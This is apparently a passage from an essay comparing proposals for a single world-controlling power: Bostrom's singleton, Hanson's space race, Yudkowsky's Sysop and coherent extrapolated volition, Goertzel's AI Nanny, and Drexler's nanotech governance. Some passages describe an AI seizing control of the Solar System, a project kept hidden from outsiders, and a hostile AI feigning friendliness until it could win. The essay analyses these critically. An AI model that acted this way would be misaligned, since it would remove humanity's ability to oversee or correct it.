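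The example assumes that a gap of one percentage point lasts for 500 periods. If music and friendship made people work better, the gap might close and the dancers would not be outcompeted. Bostrom's argument applies only where flourishing puts people at a competitive disadvantage.

Bostrom sees only two remedies: prevent ruthless agents from arising, or change what competition rewards. Prevention looks hopeless to him. Error-correcting codes could stop accidental changes when uploads copy themselves, but minds also change as they learn, enhance themselves and combine with others. A society that stopped all of this would stagnate. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves without limit and give up leisure to do it, and he can see no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

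The remaining option is to change the rewards. Bostrom would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds than ban outsourcing, because outsourcing may be the best way to do many jobs. He doubts that a free market could manage without the tax by leaving people who value flourishing to pay for it themselves, and he gives three reasons. The more productive agents might rob the eudaemonic ones, or lobby governments for unfair laws. Eudaemonic people might also change their values, or have descendants who don't share them. And even if a million people wanted flourishing to exist in the distant future, each would know that his own contribution made almost no difference and might spend the money on something else.

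In the example, a tax of 5% on the drudges' initial gains, paid to the dancers, would let both groups grow at 9.5%. Suppose a neighbouring country of the same size has only drudges and no tax. It grows at 10%, and after 500 periods it is nearly ten times as large as the country that protected its dancers. The competition has moved from individuals to countries, which is why Bostrom thinks no local power could solve the problem for long. A country that foresaw its decline might drop the tax well before anyone overtook it. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can keep a policy that sacrifices some growth.

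He also considers a general war for resources. Eudaemonic agents might survive one by joining the winning side, if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance. But the winning alliance would then be a singleton, formed through a destructive and dangerous war.

Bostrom argues that a singleton is necessary if competition would otherwise destroy what we value, but he writes that we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that it would. Even if it would, he adds, it is "a separate question what policies it makes sense to promote" today. Although one of its headings reads "Only a singleton could control evolution", the paper is nearly all conditional analysis rather than advocacy for world government.

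### Hanson's race through space

Bostrom's worry about a wasteful race to colonise space comes from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson imagined "seeds" that travel to "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. He assumed that nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it. He also assumed colonists vary in their values, act independently and have been spreading for a very long time.

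Under these assumptions, he could predict how colonists at the frontier would behave without knowing what their ancestors wanted. Let x be the distance from one oasis to the next stop and T the time between landings. If a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the trip, then the colonists multiply by G = N/A in each generation. The colonists at the very front will be those whose strategy solves this problem:

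maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Colonists with G above 1 have seeds to spare and can give up some of them for speed, for instance by leaving each oasis a little sooner. Those who do this pull ahead and become the new front. Eventually, only one seed from each oasis, on average, survives to settle another. Colonists who spend resources on building a stable, lasting civilisation fall behind. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

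Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and he gave no advice about what humans should do. In the abstract he posted to a mailing list in March 1998, the predicted destructive race depends on a lack of enforceable property rights. Bostrom goes further when he writes that the model predicts this race "in the absence of a singleton". His version requires the added assumption that only a singleton could enforce those rights, and Hanson left both property rights and coordination between colonies to future research.

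Distance is also a problem for a singleton. Hanson thought it especially hard to enforce rights against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, and Forethought's *A Nightwatchman on Every Probe* similarly argues that a central state would struggle to keep order across space. Bostrom's answer, in a footnote, is that a singleton could give every coloniser a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, and could delay expansion until it knew how to do this reliably. He calls the matter "at root a technical problem", which seems too relaxed, since the solution amounts to near-perfect control over the motives of every descendant for millions of years.

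Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, returned to the model and gave it at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants. He agreed that a strong and stable central government could control colonisation if it acted before a sufficiently varied group of colonists had got too far away for its threats and rewards to reach them. But he didn't think the frontier had to be a catastrophe. Its inhabitants would live much as wild animals and most humans in history have, and could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in such lives.

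Hanson also fears a world government more than Bostrom does. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he expects much stronger global governance in the coming centuries and thinks it would be tempted to ban interstellar colonies, since a single colony outside its control could undo its rules about population and values. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he accepts that global governance can suppress wars and help with shared problems such as climate change, but argues that without outside rivals it would be freer to silence dissent and entrench itself. It might also decay as old software and legal systems do, when their parts become so entangled that every change is difficult. The analogy isn't conclusive, and Hanson leaves open whether a simple, modular world government could avoid this decay.

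Bostrom and Hanson therefore share a model and expect some of the same centralisation. They lean towards opposite policies because they disagree about how bad life at the frontier would be and how much to trust anyone powerful enough to prevent it.

### When a singleton goes bad

Bostrom's own list of the dangers overlaps with Hanson's. The worst is that people might create a bad singleton. States can go bad too, but each harms only part of humanity. If a state ruins its economy, its rivals may overtake or invade it. Some of its people can emigrate, inventions arrive from abroad, and reformers can copy better-run countries. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so nobody can flee it, overtake it or set it an example. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger.

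A singleton has other drawbacks. An extra layer of bureaucracy might waste more than better coordination saves. A country that tried to create a singleton by force while others were still strong could start a terrible conflict, though Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton can be dangerous too. He also thinks that surveillance and mind-control technology might let a singleton suppress every internal challenge and last forever. This complicates his evolutionary argument, because a singleton must be extremely stable to keep competition in check over the long run, and that same stability would make a bad singleton inescapable.

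Bostrom doesn't weigh these dangers against those of unrestrained competition, so the two papers leave open whether anyone should work towards a singleton. He does predict that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, a claim he calls the "singleton hypothesis" and thinks "more likely true than not". He points to the long growth of political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers through city-states and nations to international organisations. A lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology might also let one power stop all others from catching up, or a catastrophe might create public support for a singleton, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. But he says cryptography might make some kinds of central control harder.

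The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, so history also shows that powers have always competed. A person can also expect a singleton without wanting one.

Bostrom's later work doesn't commit him to a singleton either. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, he allowed that people might deliberately choose a multipolar world for safety. In 2025 he made a proposal that gives companies a central role.

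### Other ways to stop the competition

Assadi calls the same danger an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over land. Thousands of years later nearly everyone was a farmer, although nobody had decided that humanity should take up agriculture.

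He names three conditions that could each, in principle, stop such a process. A world government could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but do harm in the long run. Strong multilateral coordination could let independent powers agree to avoid them. If defence were much easier than attack, a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. If he is right, Bostrom's "only a singleton" claim looks too strong.

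Assadi gives the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, whom the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied, as an example of coordination without a supreme authority. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. On a larger scale, countries agreed to limit the CFCs that were damaging the ozone layer. In future, rival powers might jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on everyone who signed it.

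Treaty bots would work only if neither side could sabotage them. In 2015, the winner of a programming contest wrote harmless-looking inspection software that could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a nuclear weapon. A country using it could have claimed credit for dismantling warheads that never existed. The other examples also differ from Bostrom's problem. Fishers can watch one another's boats, and no country lost its place in the world economy by giving up CFCs. Enforcing an agreement to permanently hold back the most productive minds in existence would require detecting and defeating every defector.

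But an agreement that strong would probably count as a singleton, since Bostrom's examples include a stable alliance of leading powers as well as the self-enforcing moral code. Assadi himself says the boundary is fuzzy, and he isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789). Multilateral coordination is therefore compatible with Bostrom's claim, but only because the claim doesn't require what most people would call a world government.

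Defensive advantage is a more serious exception. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from the good land on the major continents, but the people of the Andaman Islands could keep their way of life as long as no ship could reach them. Space may offer the same protection, because the expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another. People who care about flourishing might compete as hard as anyone until they were safe, and only then start to live as they wished. In the growth example, the dancers would match the drudges' 10% growth for 500 periods and still hold half of everything at the end. This works only if they still want to dance by then, and Bostrom doubts that their values would survive so long.

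A strong defence can save eudaemonic agents from extinction, but it can't stop others from taking everything that nobody yet owns, much as farmers took the continents while the Andamanese kept their islands. Bostrom would call that outcome a disaster because so much possible flourishing would never happen. Someone who would be content for flourishing to survive somewhere needn't accept that a singleton is necessary.

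Assadi also shows how to put numbers on the danger. If competition is bound to win when all three conditions are absent, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

Someone who put these at 60%, 50% and 50% would have to accept at least a 15% chance, before allowing for extinction or an AI takeover coming first. The figure is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to act, or break up after a million years. Any such numbers are guesses, but under this formula a person can dismiss the danger only if they are very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold.

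Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be better than starting to build a world government, which would raise the risk of a global tyranny. He also doubts how much anyone can do, because if competition is strong enough to determine the long-run future, people's decisions today may have little effect on it.

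## A benevolent machine as guardian: Yudkowsky and Goertzel

One of the singletons on Bostrom's list is a friendly superintelligence that nobody else could threaten. Yudkowsky (2001) had already described such a machine in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Most of this nearly book-length work is about designing the goals of a "Friendly AI", his term for a self-improving AI that reliably acts for the good of humans and other minds. Only a few pages deal with how people would live once such a machine existed, but they sketch a fairly complete political order.

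### One operating system for the Solar System

Yudkowsky expected the first AI beyond human level, which he called the Transition Guide, to become far more capable than any group of people. If it could work out how proteins fold, it might not need its own factories to start building nanotechnology, because it could order custom DNA and proteins from commercial laboratories. It would then have to decide how much power to take and how much of the future to determine for everyone.

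Yudkowsky thought the AI would probably choose what he called the Sysop Scenario, after the "system operator" who runs a computer network. The AI would become the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and later for all of human space. People would live much as they liked, and the AI would step in only when someone tried to coerce or abuse another mind. For example, someone who began turning his own matter into a laser weapon pointed at a neighbour's home would get an "illegal operation" error.

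The change would come quickly. The AI would develop nanotechnology, turn itself into the Sysop and sweep the Earth with microscopic machines. Everyone alive, regardless of wealth, could then upload and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System, stay on Earth, or take time to decide. Those who stayed might keep the whole planet. Yudkowsky thought this fair if they made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as Earth does of the Solar System's mass. That fraction is only about three millionths, so 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough.

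If the Sysop divided everything equally again each time someone made a copy, Yudkowsky wrote, humanity might clone itself into poverty within three seconds. He suggested dividing the Solar System once, among the people alive at the time, and tracking property rights from then on. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to hand over enough matter, energy and computing power for that citizen to live on. Someone who owned a hundred such portions could make at most 99 copies and keep one portion for herself. Hanson's contract lawyer could start her copies in debt and leave them to work it off. Under Yudkowsky's rule she would have to endow each one, so no copy would need to accept subsistence wages to survive.

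The Sysop resembles a libertarian minimal state in how little it forbids, but it would have to watch a great deal. Yudkowsky expected it to keep a presence on Earth even if everyone there had rejected advanced technology, to make sure that nobody created "a tormentable AI on their home computer". The Sysop would therefore need to know what every computer was running. Hanson ran into the same difficulty when he considered a minimum wage for uploads. Yudkowsky hoped that the Sysop would be "utterly unobtrusive", and people might mind a machine less than a police force with the same access, but it would still keep everyone under permanent surveillance.

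### Why not many independent communities?

Yudkowsky took the obvious alternative from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are uploads living in "polises", small computers that each hold an enormous number of citizens. Each AI that passed the human level could run its own polis, and people could choose the one whose rules they liked. Yudkowsky doubted that this system would last because, even if most of the AIs were good, with enough of them one would eventually be an aggressor. It would absorb everyone in the Solar System not already protected by another superintelligence's impregnable defences.

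He gave no numbers, but his reasoning can be written as a formula. If each new AI independently has a probability p of being an aggressor, the chance that at least one of n AIs is an aggressor is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of independent AIs | Chance of at least one aggressor if p = 1% | Chance of at least one aggressor if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | Nearly 100% |
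| 300 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

A Sysop would prevent any further superintelligences from being built. But the Sysop itself has the same probability p of being bad, and if it is, no other superintelligence will exist to resist it. The argument therefore supports building a single guardian only if its builders can make p very small. The formula also assumes that earlier AIs do nothing about later ones, but several good AIs might agree to inspect every new AI. An alliance strong enough to do this would count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, though it would spread power more widely than a Sysop.

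The strong defensive advantage Assadi describes would keep an aggressor out, but Yudkowsky saw that it would protect torturers just as well. The rulers of an evil polis could create trillions of people to torment, and nobody outside could break in. With a Sysop underneath them, communities could still have different rules, but any attempt to abuse a mind would fail.

This second argument is better because it holds even if aggressors are rare and always lose. But it means that no community can be fully sovereign. The guardian must also be right about which beings can suffer and what counts as abuse, since nobody could overrule it.

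Yudkowsky saw no good reason for the Transition Guide not to race towards the greatest power it could obtain. To the common objection that nobody should have so much power, he replied that we fear power because we live among humans, who evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI has no such ancestry. His conclusion depended strictly on the claim that power corrupts only humans, and he wanted the AI to be able to reconsider the question. But even an incorruptible AI could be dangerous if its goal were slightly wrong, because it would pursue that goal with the same power.

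Yudkowsky called the Sysop Scenario his personal opinion and said that a Friendly AI's programmers would not get to choose it. The AI would adopt it only as a means to a good outcome. If no single entity could be trusted with power, or if people who hated Sysops would suffer more than the victims of evil polises, a Friendly AI would set up several independent civilisations instead. The scenario is therefore a forecast of what a good machine would decide. Yudkowsky proposed building a machine fit to make that decision, which would leave an AI to determine how the Solar System is governed.

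### Coherent extrapolated volition

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such an AI should act on everyone's wishes, corrected for ignorance and haste.

Yudkowsky explains the correction with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition", what he would want if he knew the facts, is to take box B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out humanity's volition in the same way. It would model what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed.

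The calculation would weigh how strong and clear a preference was, as well as how many people held it. A confused and minor preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Stopping something would take less agreement than making it happen. For example, there might be an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. The AI shouldn't then fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake we have. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should shut down safely instead of guessing.

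Yudkowsky revised even these rules within two days of writing them, deciding that they described a pleasant place to live and might not belong in the first program. Coherent extrapolated volition was only an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for working out what humanity wanted in its place. That might be a constitution, a legislature, a different AI or no AI.

This left much less for the designer to decide. In 2001, Yudkowsky's short summary of Friendliness had included an end to involuntary pain, death and coercion, and the Sysop's one great rule followed from it. In 2004, even the ban on coercion depended on humanity's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky wrote that he used to be a libertarian who would have ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but was no longer sure. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights, but he refused to write one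 himself because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

His main reason was that moral views improve. Slavery once seemed normal but horrifies people now, and something that seems harmless today may horrify people in the future. Programmers who built their own principles into a superintelligence could make their mistakes permanent. A short list of principles would also omit most of what people care about. If human psychology had 245 separate drives and the programmers copied only ten, the AI would ignore the other 235.

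Yudkowsky also had a political reason, which he explained with a thought experiment. Al-Qaeda terrorists who can build a superintelligence, and who sincerely fear getting it wrong, ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, since he would never do it. They need advice that each side would want the other to take. Yudkowsky thought this would be to include the whole world and to extrapolate far enough to escape one's own errors, and he concluded that he should follow that advice himself. He hoped this would give rival projects less to fight over, though he admitted that he didn't know whether it would.

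### Tyrannical majorities and other objections

The most serious objection is that extrapolated humanity might not be very nice. Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20% of people care about fairness. The other 80% could let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, which is the evil polis the Sysop was supposed to prevent. He called this "a real possibility" but still would not have programmers block it in advance, because by fixing the result they would be taking over the world.

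A reader who realised during the exchange that he was "a pure libertarian" objected that the procedure could coerce people who had never accepted it. He asked why each person's own volition should not govern that person's life. Yudkowsky answered that a collective procedure could later hand power to individuals, but an individual one could never revise the rules that divide people from one another. He also worried that a machine that followed only a baby's wishes might turn the baby into something very strange, because nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that it should become a human adult.

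The babies are a good reason not to fix an individualist rule too early, but a collective procedure can also prevent later changes. In Yudkowsky's example, the unkind 80% might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and nothing in the procedure would guarantee them another vote.

Yudkowsky suggested a "Last Judge" as a possible safeguard. This tolerant and broad-minded person would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it. If their first definition of humanity's wishes failed, he would allow them perhaps three attempts in total. Choosing among three options would give them log₂3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

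The Judge's job may be impossible to do well. Yudkowsky pointed out that an American from 1800 would be appalled by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Judge who rejected anything that horrified him might therefore veto moral progress, but if he learned to distrust his horror, he might approve a disaster.

People's wishes might also fail to agree. Yudkowsky expected knowledge and reflection to remove many disagreements. He also thought that if Israelis and Palestinians hated each other, their hatreds would cancel out, while Gandhi's love for everyone would add to the love that others felt. His view seems too hopeful about conflicts in which both sides understand the facts and want the same land. He did accept that humanity might want nothing coherent, and he said that an AI must never force an answer in that case.

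Three months earlier, Ben Goertzel had raised a related problem in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), where he discussed Yudkowsky's earlier ideal of "humaneness", the qualities that humans wish they had. He suspected that different ways of combining people's wishes would give different results. He noted that most people think belief in God is a good part of human nature, while he thought it did harm and didn't want to pass it on to an AI. He said that asking what wiser humans would want doesn't solve this, because someone must first define "wiser".

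When a reader later asked Yudkowsky about wisdom, he answered that the AI should start with what people now judge to be wise, work out what they would think if they knew more, and repeat the step. This gives the AI a procedure, but the result could depend on how the programmers arrange the steps. Yudkowsky himself said that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

He regarded most of these arguments as a distraction from the harder technical problem of designing an AI that would not accidentally wipe out humanity while pursuing a fixed goal. On the SL4 mailing list, he announced that anyone who wanted to speculate about what the procedure would produce must first donate to the Singularity Institute. A $10 donation allowed 48 hours of argument and $1,000 allowed it until the Singularity, but people could still point out problems without donating.

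### Hanson's objection to a project that takes over the world

Robin Hanson wasn't willing to put off the politics. According to Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he and Yudkowsky argued at length on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and then in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. "Foom" is the sudden leap in ability that Yudkowsky expected once an AI could improve itself. Much of the debate was about how fast this leap would be and whether it would happen in one place, and therefore whether a single project could ever impose a plan on the world.

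In the live debate transcribed in Yudkowsky and Hanson's book, Hanson argues that most innovation consists of many small improvements, which leak from one team to another. Yudkowsky replies that a few deep insights, such as the scientific method, can make the rest possible, and that an organisation willing to do what secrecy requires can keep its secrets, as the US National Security Agency does. Hanson asks why, in that case, companies don't keep more secrets. He grants that he would fear a machine whose mental capacity matched that of the rest of civilisation, but he doubts that one machine could reach that level alone.

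They agreed that a faster leap makes it more likely, other things being equal, that one project will pull ahead. But Hanson wanted to compare the leap with the speed of everything else, since a year would be a long time in an economy that doubled every month. A 2016 post on Econlib sided with him. It accepted that a hostile AI might pretend to be friendly until it was almost certain of winning, but rejected, at least in spirit, the idea that AIs would gain ability very rapidly.

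Yudkowsky and Hanson argued directly about politics in December 2008. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) answered a post in which Hanson had contrasted their visions of the future. He thought it unfair to describe his plan as declaring total war on humanity or as creating "a God to rule over us all". Good programmers, he wrote, would not give an AI their own politics, libertarian or socialist. He was strongly individualistic, and his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He imagined that a good superintelligence would improve the rules by which the world works, recede until it was as "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish when people no longer needed it. If that counts as a god, he said, then so does the present arrangement under which everyone ages and dies.

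Hanson replied in the comments that an AI built to carry out the result of a fair process would still be carrying out what its builders loved. He said many people would not be grateful and would see the attempt to put the world under its control as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to cut a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie. He added that by Hanson's logic, George Washington was just a tyrant who wanted democracy. Another reader pointed out that Washington had personally crushed the Whiskey Rebellion, in which farmers resisted paying for the new government's debts.

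The pie example answers an accusation of greed, but Hanson was complaining about authority. People can resent even a fair division if they never agreed to let this person make it. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI predicts that people would consent, but nobody asks them. The lack of consent is also a practical problem. Hanson noted that if the leap took two years and outsiders noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". The plan might therefore depend on hiding the AI from the people whose wishes it was supposed to carry out.

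Another commenter made the best case for Yudkowsky, arguing that if a sudden leap is possible, someone will probably cause one eventually, and the resulting AI will be able to act on whatever goals it has. Refusing to choose those goals would only leave the choice to someone less careful. This argument is strong for anyone who accepts that a sudden leap is possible. Hanson didn't, so he could reject the emergency that seemed to justify one project acting for everyone.

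Some readers disliked any concentration of power, whoever held it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK* described an almost phobic fear of government and was terrified by any government with absolute power. The same commenter suggested that Yudkowsky and Hanson might be describing different periods, with Hanson's competing uploads coming first and a single dominant power following much later.

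### Goertzel's Buddha and Big Brother

Goertzel also thought AI would soon outgrow humanity, but he was less sure that anyone should let it. In his 2004 essay, he described two options. The "AI Buddha" would rewrite itself repeatedly until it was vastly superintelligent. The "AI Big Brother" would be a dictator that had stability as a main goal, kept the peace and stopped people from creating dangerous technologies.

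Goertzel's AI Buddha would follow what he called Voluntary Joyous Growth, which means maximising happiness, growth and choice. Growth meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He included it because a universe that maximised happiness alone might end up as one endless orgasm with no thought in it. He included choice because an AI that pursued only joy and growth might painlessly replace humans with something better. When two beings want incompatible things, the AI would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth, so choice isn't an absolute right.

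That protects humans poorly, because they would lose many such contests against more capable minds. Goertzel admitted that he couldn't guarantee that anyone could go on living as before. He felt great affection for humanity, but wrote that leaving a legacy of voluntary joyous growth mattered much more than whether the human race lasted for millions of years. Yudkowsky's extrapolation gives humans a stronger position because it starts from what they care about.

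Goertzel objected to Friendly AI on technical grounds. He thought that a "big messy" bundle of human values would probably not survive repeated self-modification, and that a simple, abstract principle had a better chance. He offered this as an intuition to test on primitive self-modifying AIs. He also thought that an AI would probably seize power for itself only if someone had programmed it with a lust for power. In 2010 he was still unpersuaded by what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", roughly that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably be disastrous. *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* quotes his complaint that he had never seen a clear logical argument for it.

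The Big Brother option came from Goertzel's fear of what people would do with other technologies. Once molecular manufacturing or advanced genetic engineering was cheap, a moderately intelligent person might be able to destroy all life on Earth. Goertzel did not expect humanity to renounce such technologies, and he thought safeguards could work only in a worldwide police state, which a machine might run better than people would. He also gave this machine a kinder name, the "Singularity Steward".

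The Steward would be somewhat smarter than humans but would not try to improve itself. Goertzel thought such an AI would be much easier to build than a safe self-improving one. It would search huge amounts of surveillance data for plots and forbidden research. It might even scan people's brains in real time for thoughts of murder or of building self-modifying AI, and in extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious researchers. Yet Goertzel thought life under it could be close to utopian, with plenty for everyone and small city-states of like-minded people. The Steward and selected scientists would study the forbidden technologies very slowly, and nobody would use them to transform humanity unless the Steward and the vast majority of humans agreed.

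Yudkowsky's Sysop might know as much about everyone as the Steward would, but it would use the knowledge to stop people from abusing one another. The Steward would also police ideas, without superior wisdom to justify it, since its designers would deliberately keep it only a little smarter than the people it watched. Goertzel also saw a political problem, which was that the most likely builder of a Steward is a power bloc that wants one for its own purposes. He hoped that a small group with good intentions, perhaps within the United Nations, would build it instead, but he didn't explain how to make sure that this group would build one first.

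Goertzel had a "tentative preference" for the AI Buddha, which he found more appealing but also riskier. However, he recommended deciding later. He wanted researchers to experiment first with AI below the human level, publish what they learned and persuade as many people as possible to take part in the decision. He thought humanity should then build the Steward if self-improving AI looked too dangerous, or superintelligence as fast as possible if the danger looked acceptable. Since nobody could promise that people could keep their old lives, he saw three ways to proceed: lie to them, persuade them that the risk was worth taking, or go ahead against their will. He chose persuasion, which partly answers the objection that Hanson later made to Yudkowsky.

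Goertzel returned to the Steward in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). The "AI Nanny" would have limited intelligence but access to surveillance systems worldwide, which it would use to stop anyone from creating superintelligence too early. It would have to give up power within 200 years. This deadline makes the arrangement less frightening only if the machine keeps to it, and by then nobody else would be strong enough to force it to.

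### From building the machine to banning it

In 2001, Yudkowsky opposed both regulating AI and giving it up. He thought that a committee or the US Congress would demand the safeguards that sounded best, such as unbreakable laws of robotics, and that these would not work. He also thought a court could not verify that a programmer had really understood Friendliness. He preferred to trust the most advanced projects, because he expected them to have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem well.

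Yudkowsky was even more dismissive of "relinquishment", computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up the most dangerous technologies. Joy kept writing that "we" must do this, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He argued that if most countries banned AI, computers would keep improving until a rogue state, then a small faction and finally a lone hacker could build it. As a test, he invited anyone who disagreed to get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons first. He also warned that people might prefer a 5% chance of no danger and a 95% chance of a 90% risk, which is about an 86% risk overall, to facing a 20% risk for certain. His own strategy was to support Friendly AI and try to get it built before anything worse.

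In a March 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. This was close to what he had earlier called impossible. An open letter that month had called for a moratorium on AI development, which he argued did not go nearly far enough. He wanted states to limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, track sales of specialised chips and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also calls for an enforced international halt.

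The book takes a very different view of the people building AI from the one Yudkowsky held in 2001. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a discussion of the book on a University of Texas website, reports that the two authors think researchers and investors press on despite the danger because they want wealth, glory or the satisfaction of solving a hard problem. If they are right, the brightest team in the field won't necessarily be cautious, and the selection process Yudkowsky once preferred to regulation may favour reckless people.

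In the card game, p is close to 1 if nobody knows how to make the first AI friendly. Drawing one card is then almost as bad as drawing a hundred, and the only safe policy is not to draw. So Yudkowsky could keep his old reasoning about competing superintelligences and still reverse his advice.

Yudkowsky's old objection to relinquishment still applies, because a ban needs the collective "we" that he said did not exist. Limits on computing power would partly answer it, since they aim to stop the steady growth in computing that he expected to defeat any ban. Training a leading AI also now takes large data centres full of specialised chips, and inspectors can find these much more easily than a hacker in a basement. But a government that refused to sign would face the threat of an air strike, possibly from a nuclear-armed rival, and might not believe that the purpose was to save everyone. Hanson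 had warned that people would treat an attempt to build a world-controlling AI as an act of war, and enforcing Yudkowsky's ban could require an actual military attack.

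## States and international institutions: Drexler, Hughes and Caplan

Yudkowsky's worldwide halt would rely on governments to enforce it. Decades earlier, in *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) considered a worldwide ban on nanotechnology and decided it wouldn't work. He wanted the democracies to develop the technology together, stay ahead of everyone else and use their lead to build defences.

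Drexler was writing mainly about assemblers, tiny machines that would carry out molecular manufacturing. An assembler that can also copy itself is a replicator, and a few could soon become an enormous number. Some might escape and turn living things into more replicators, an accident he called "gray goo". Someone might also release them on purpose. A single speck of the wrong replicator might be enough to destroy all life, whereas a nuclear arsenal takes rare materials and large factories to build.

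Drexler was afraid of governments too. Rulers have always needed people to grow food, work and fight for them, which has limited how badly they could treat their subjects. A state with replicators and advanced AI could do without its people and might get rid of them. Libertarians would share this distrust of the state, but Drexler didn't conclude that states should stay out of the matter.

### Why Drexler rejected a worldwide ban

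Drexler began with the mildest measures. Individual researchers could refuse to work on assemblers, but the most careful people would be the most likely to refuse, leaving the work to others. A single country could ban the research, but a rival would then take the lead, and in 1986 that rival could have been the Soviet Union.

A treaty might stop everyone at once, but only if each country could check that the others were obeying it. Research that leads towards assemblers is harder to monitor than missile silos, which satellites can count, because it looks like ordinary chemistry, biology and computing and goes on in small laboratories that mostly have good reasons to exist. A country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage, so even one hidden programme would defeat the treaty's purpose. One power could try to impose the ban by force, but it would have to subdue nuclear-armed states and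 might start the catastrophe it wanted to prevent.

Researchers have since tried to answer the verification objection for AI. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, makes pessimistic assumptions about how hard it will be to check compliance and still describes workable methods. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes a treaty with an international monitoring body, though he admits that inspectors may struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that a halt could succeed even if some countries refused to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could detect and deter development elsewhere. Drexler's objection was stronger for assemblers than it is for AI today,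 because chemistry laboratories don't depend on a handful of factories that a coalition could control.

After rejecting suppression, Drexler considered who should lead. If one nation raced ahead alone, its rivals might attack before it became too strong. He didn't expect a balance of power to last either, because replicators could let a state build new weapons so quickly that a small lead became an overwhelming one. The state could also use them to conquer, whereas nuclear weapons can destroy a country but are of little use for taking it over intact.

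Drexler preferred to combine several strategies. He thought the democracies should pool their research, since they already knew how to work together, and keep their lead without using it to threaten anyone. He wanted them to delay the most dangerous applications for as long as they could and develop defences in the meantime. He also hoped for some cooperation with the Soviet Union.

This plan relied on the democracies remaining allies. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a 1991 book that Drexler wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes how they might fall out. In one scenario, Japan takes the lead in molecular manufacturing, Europe watches with hostility, and the United States hurries to catch up. All sides start military programmes, some secret, and war games leave their strategists badly shaken. The chapter also suggests that a weaker Soviet Union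 could loosen the ties between the democracies, which a common enemy had helped to hold together.

### Active shields

The defences, which Drexler called "active shields", would be automatic systems that find and destroy dangerous replicators, roughly as white blood cells attack bacteria. He wanted designers to make them incapable of attacking anything else, and to use several independently designed parts for each job so that one mistake wouldn't disable the whole system.

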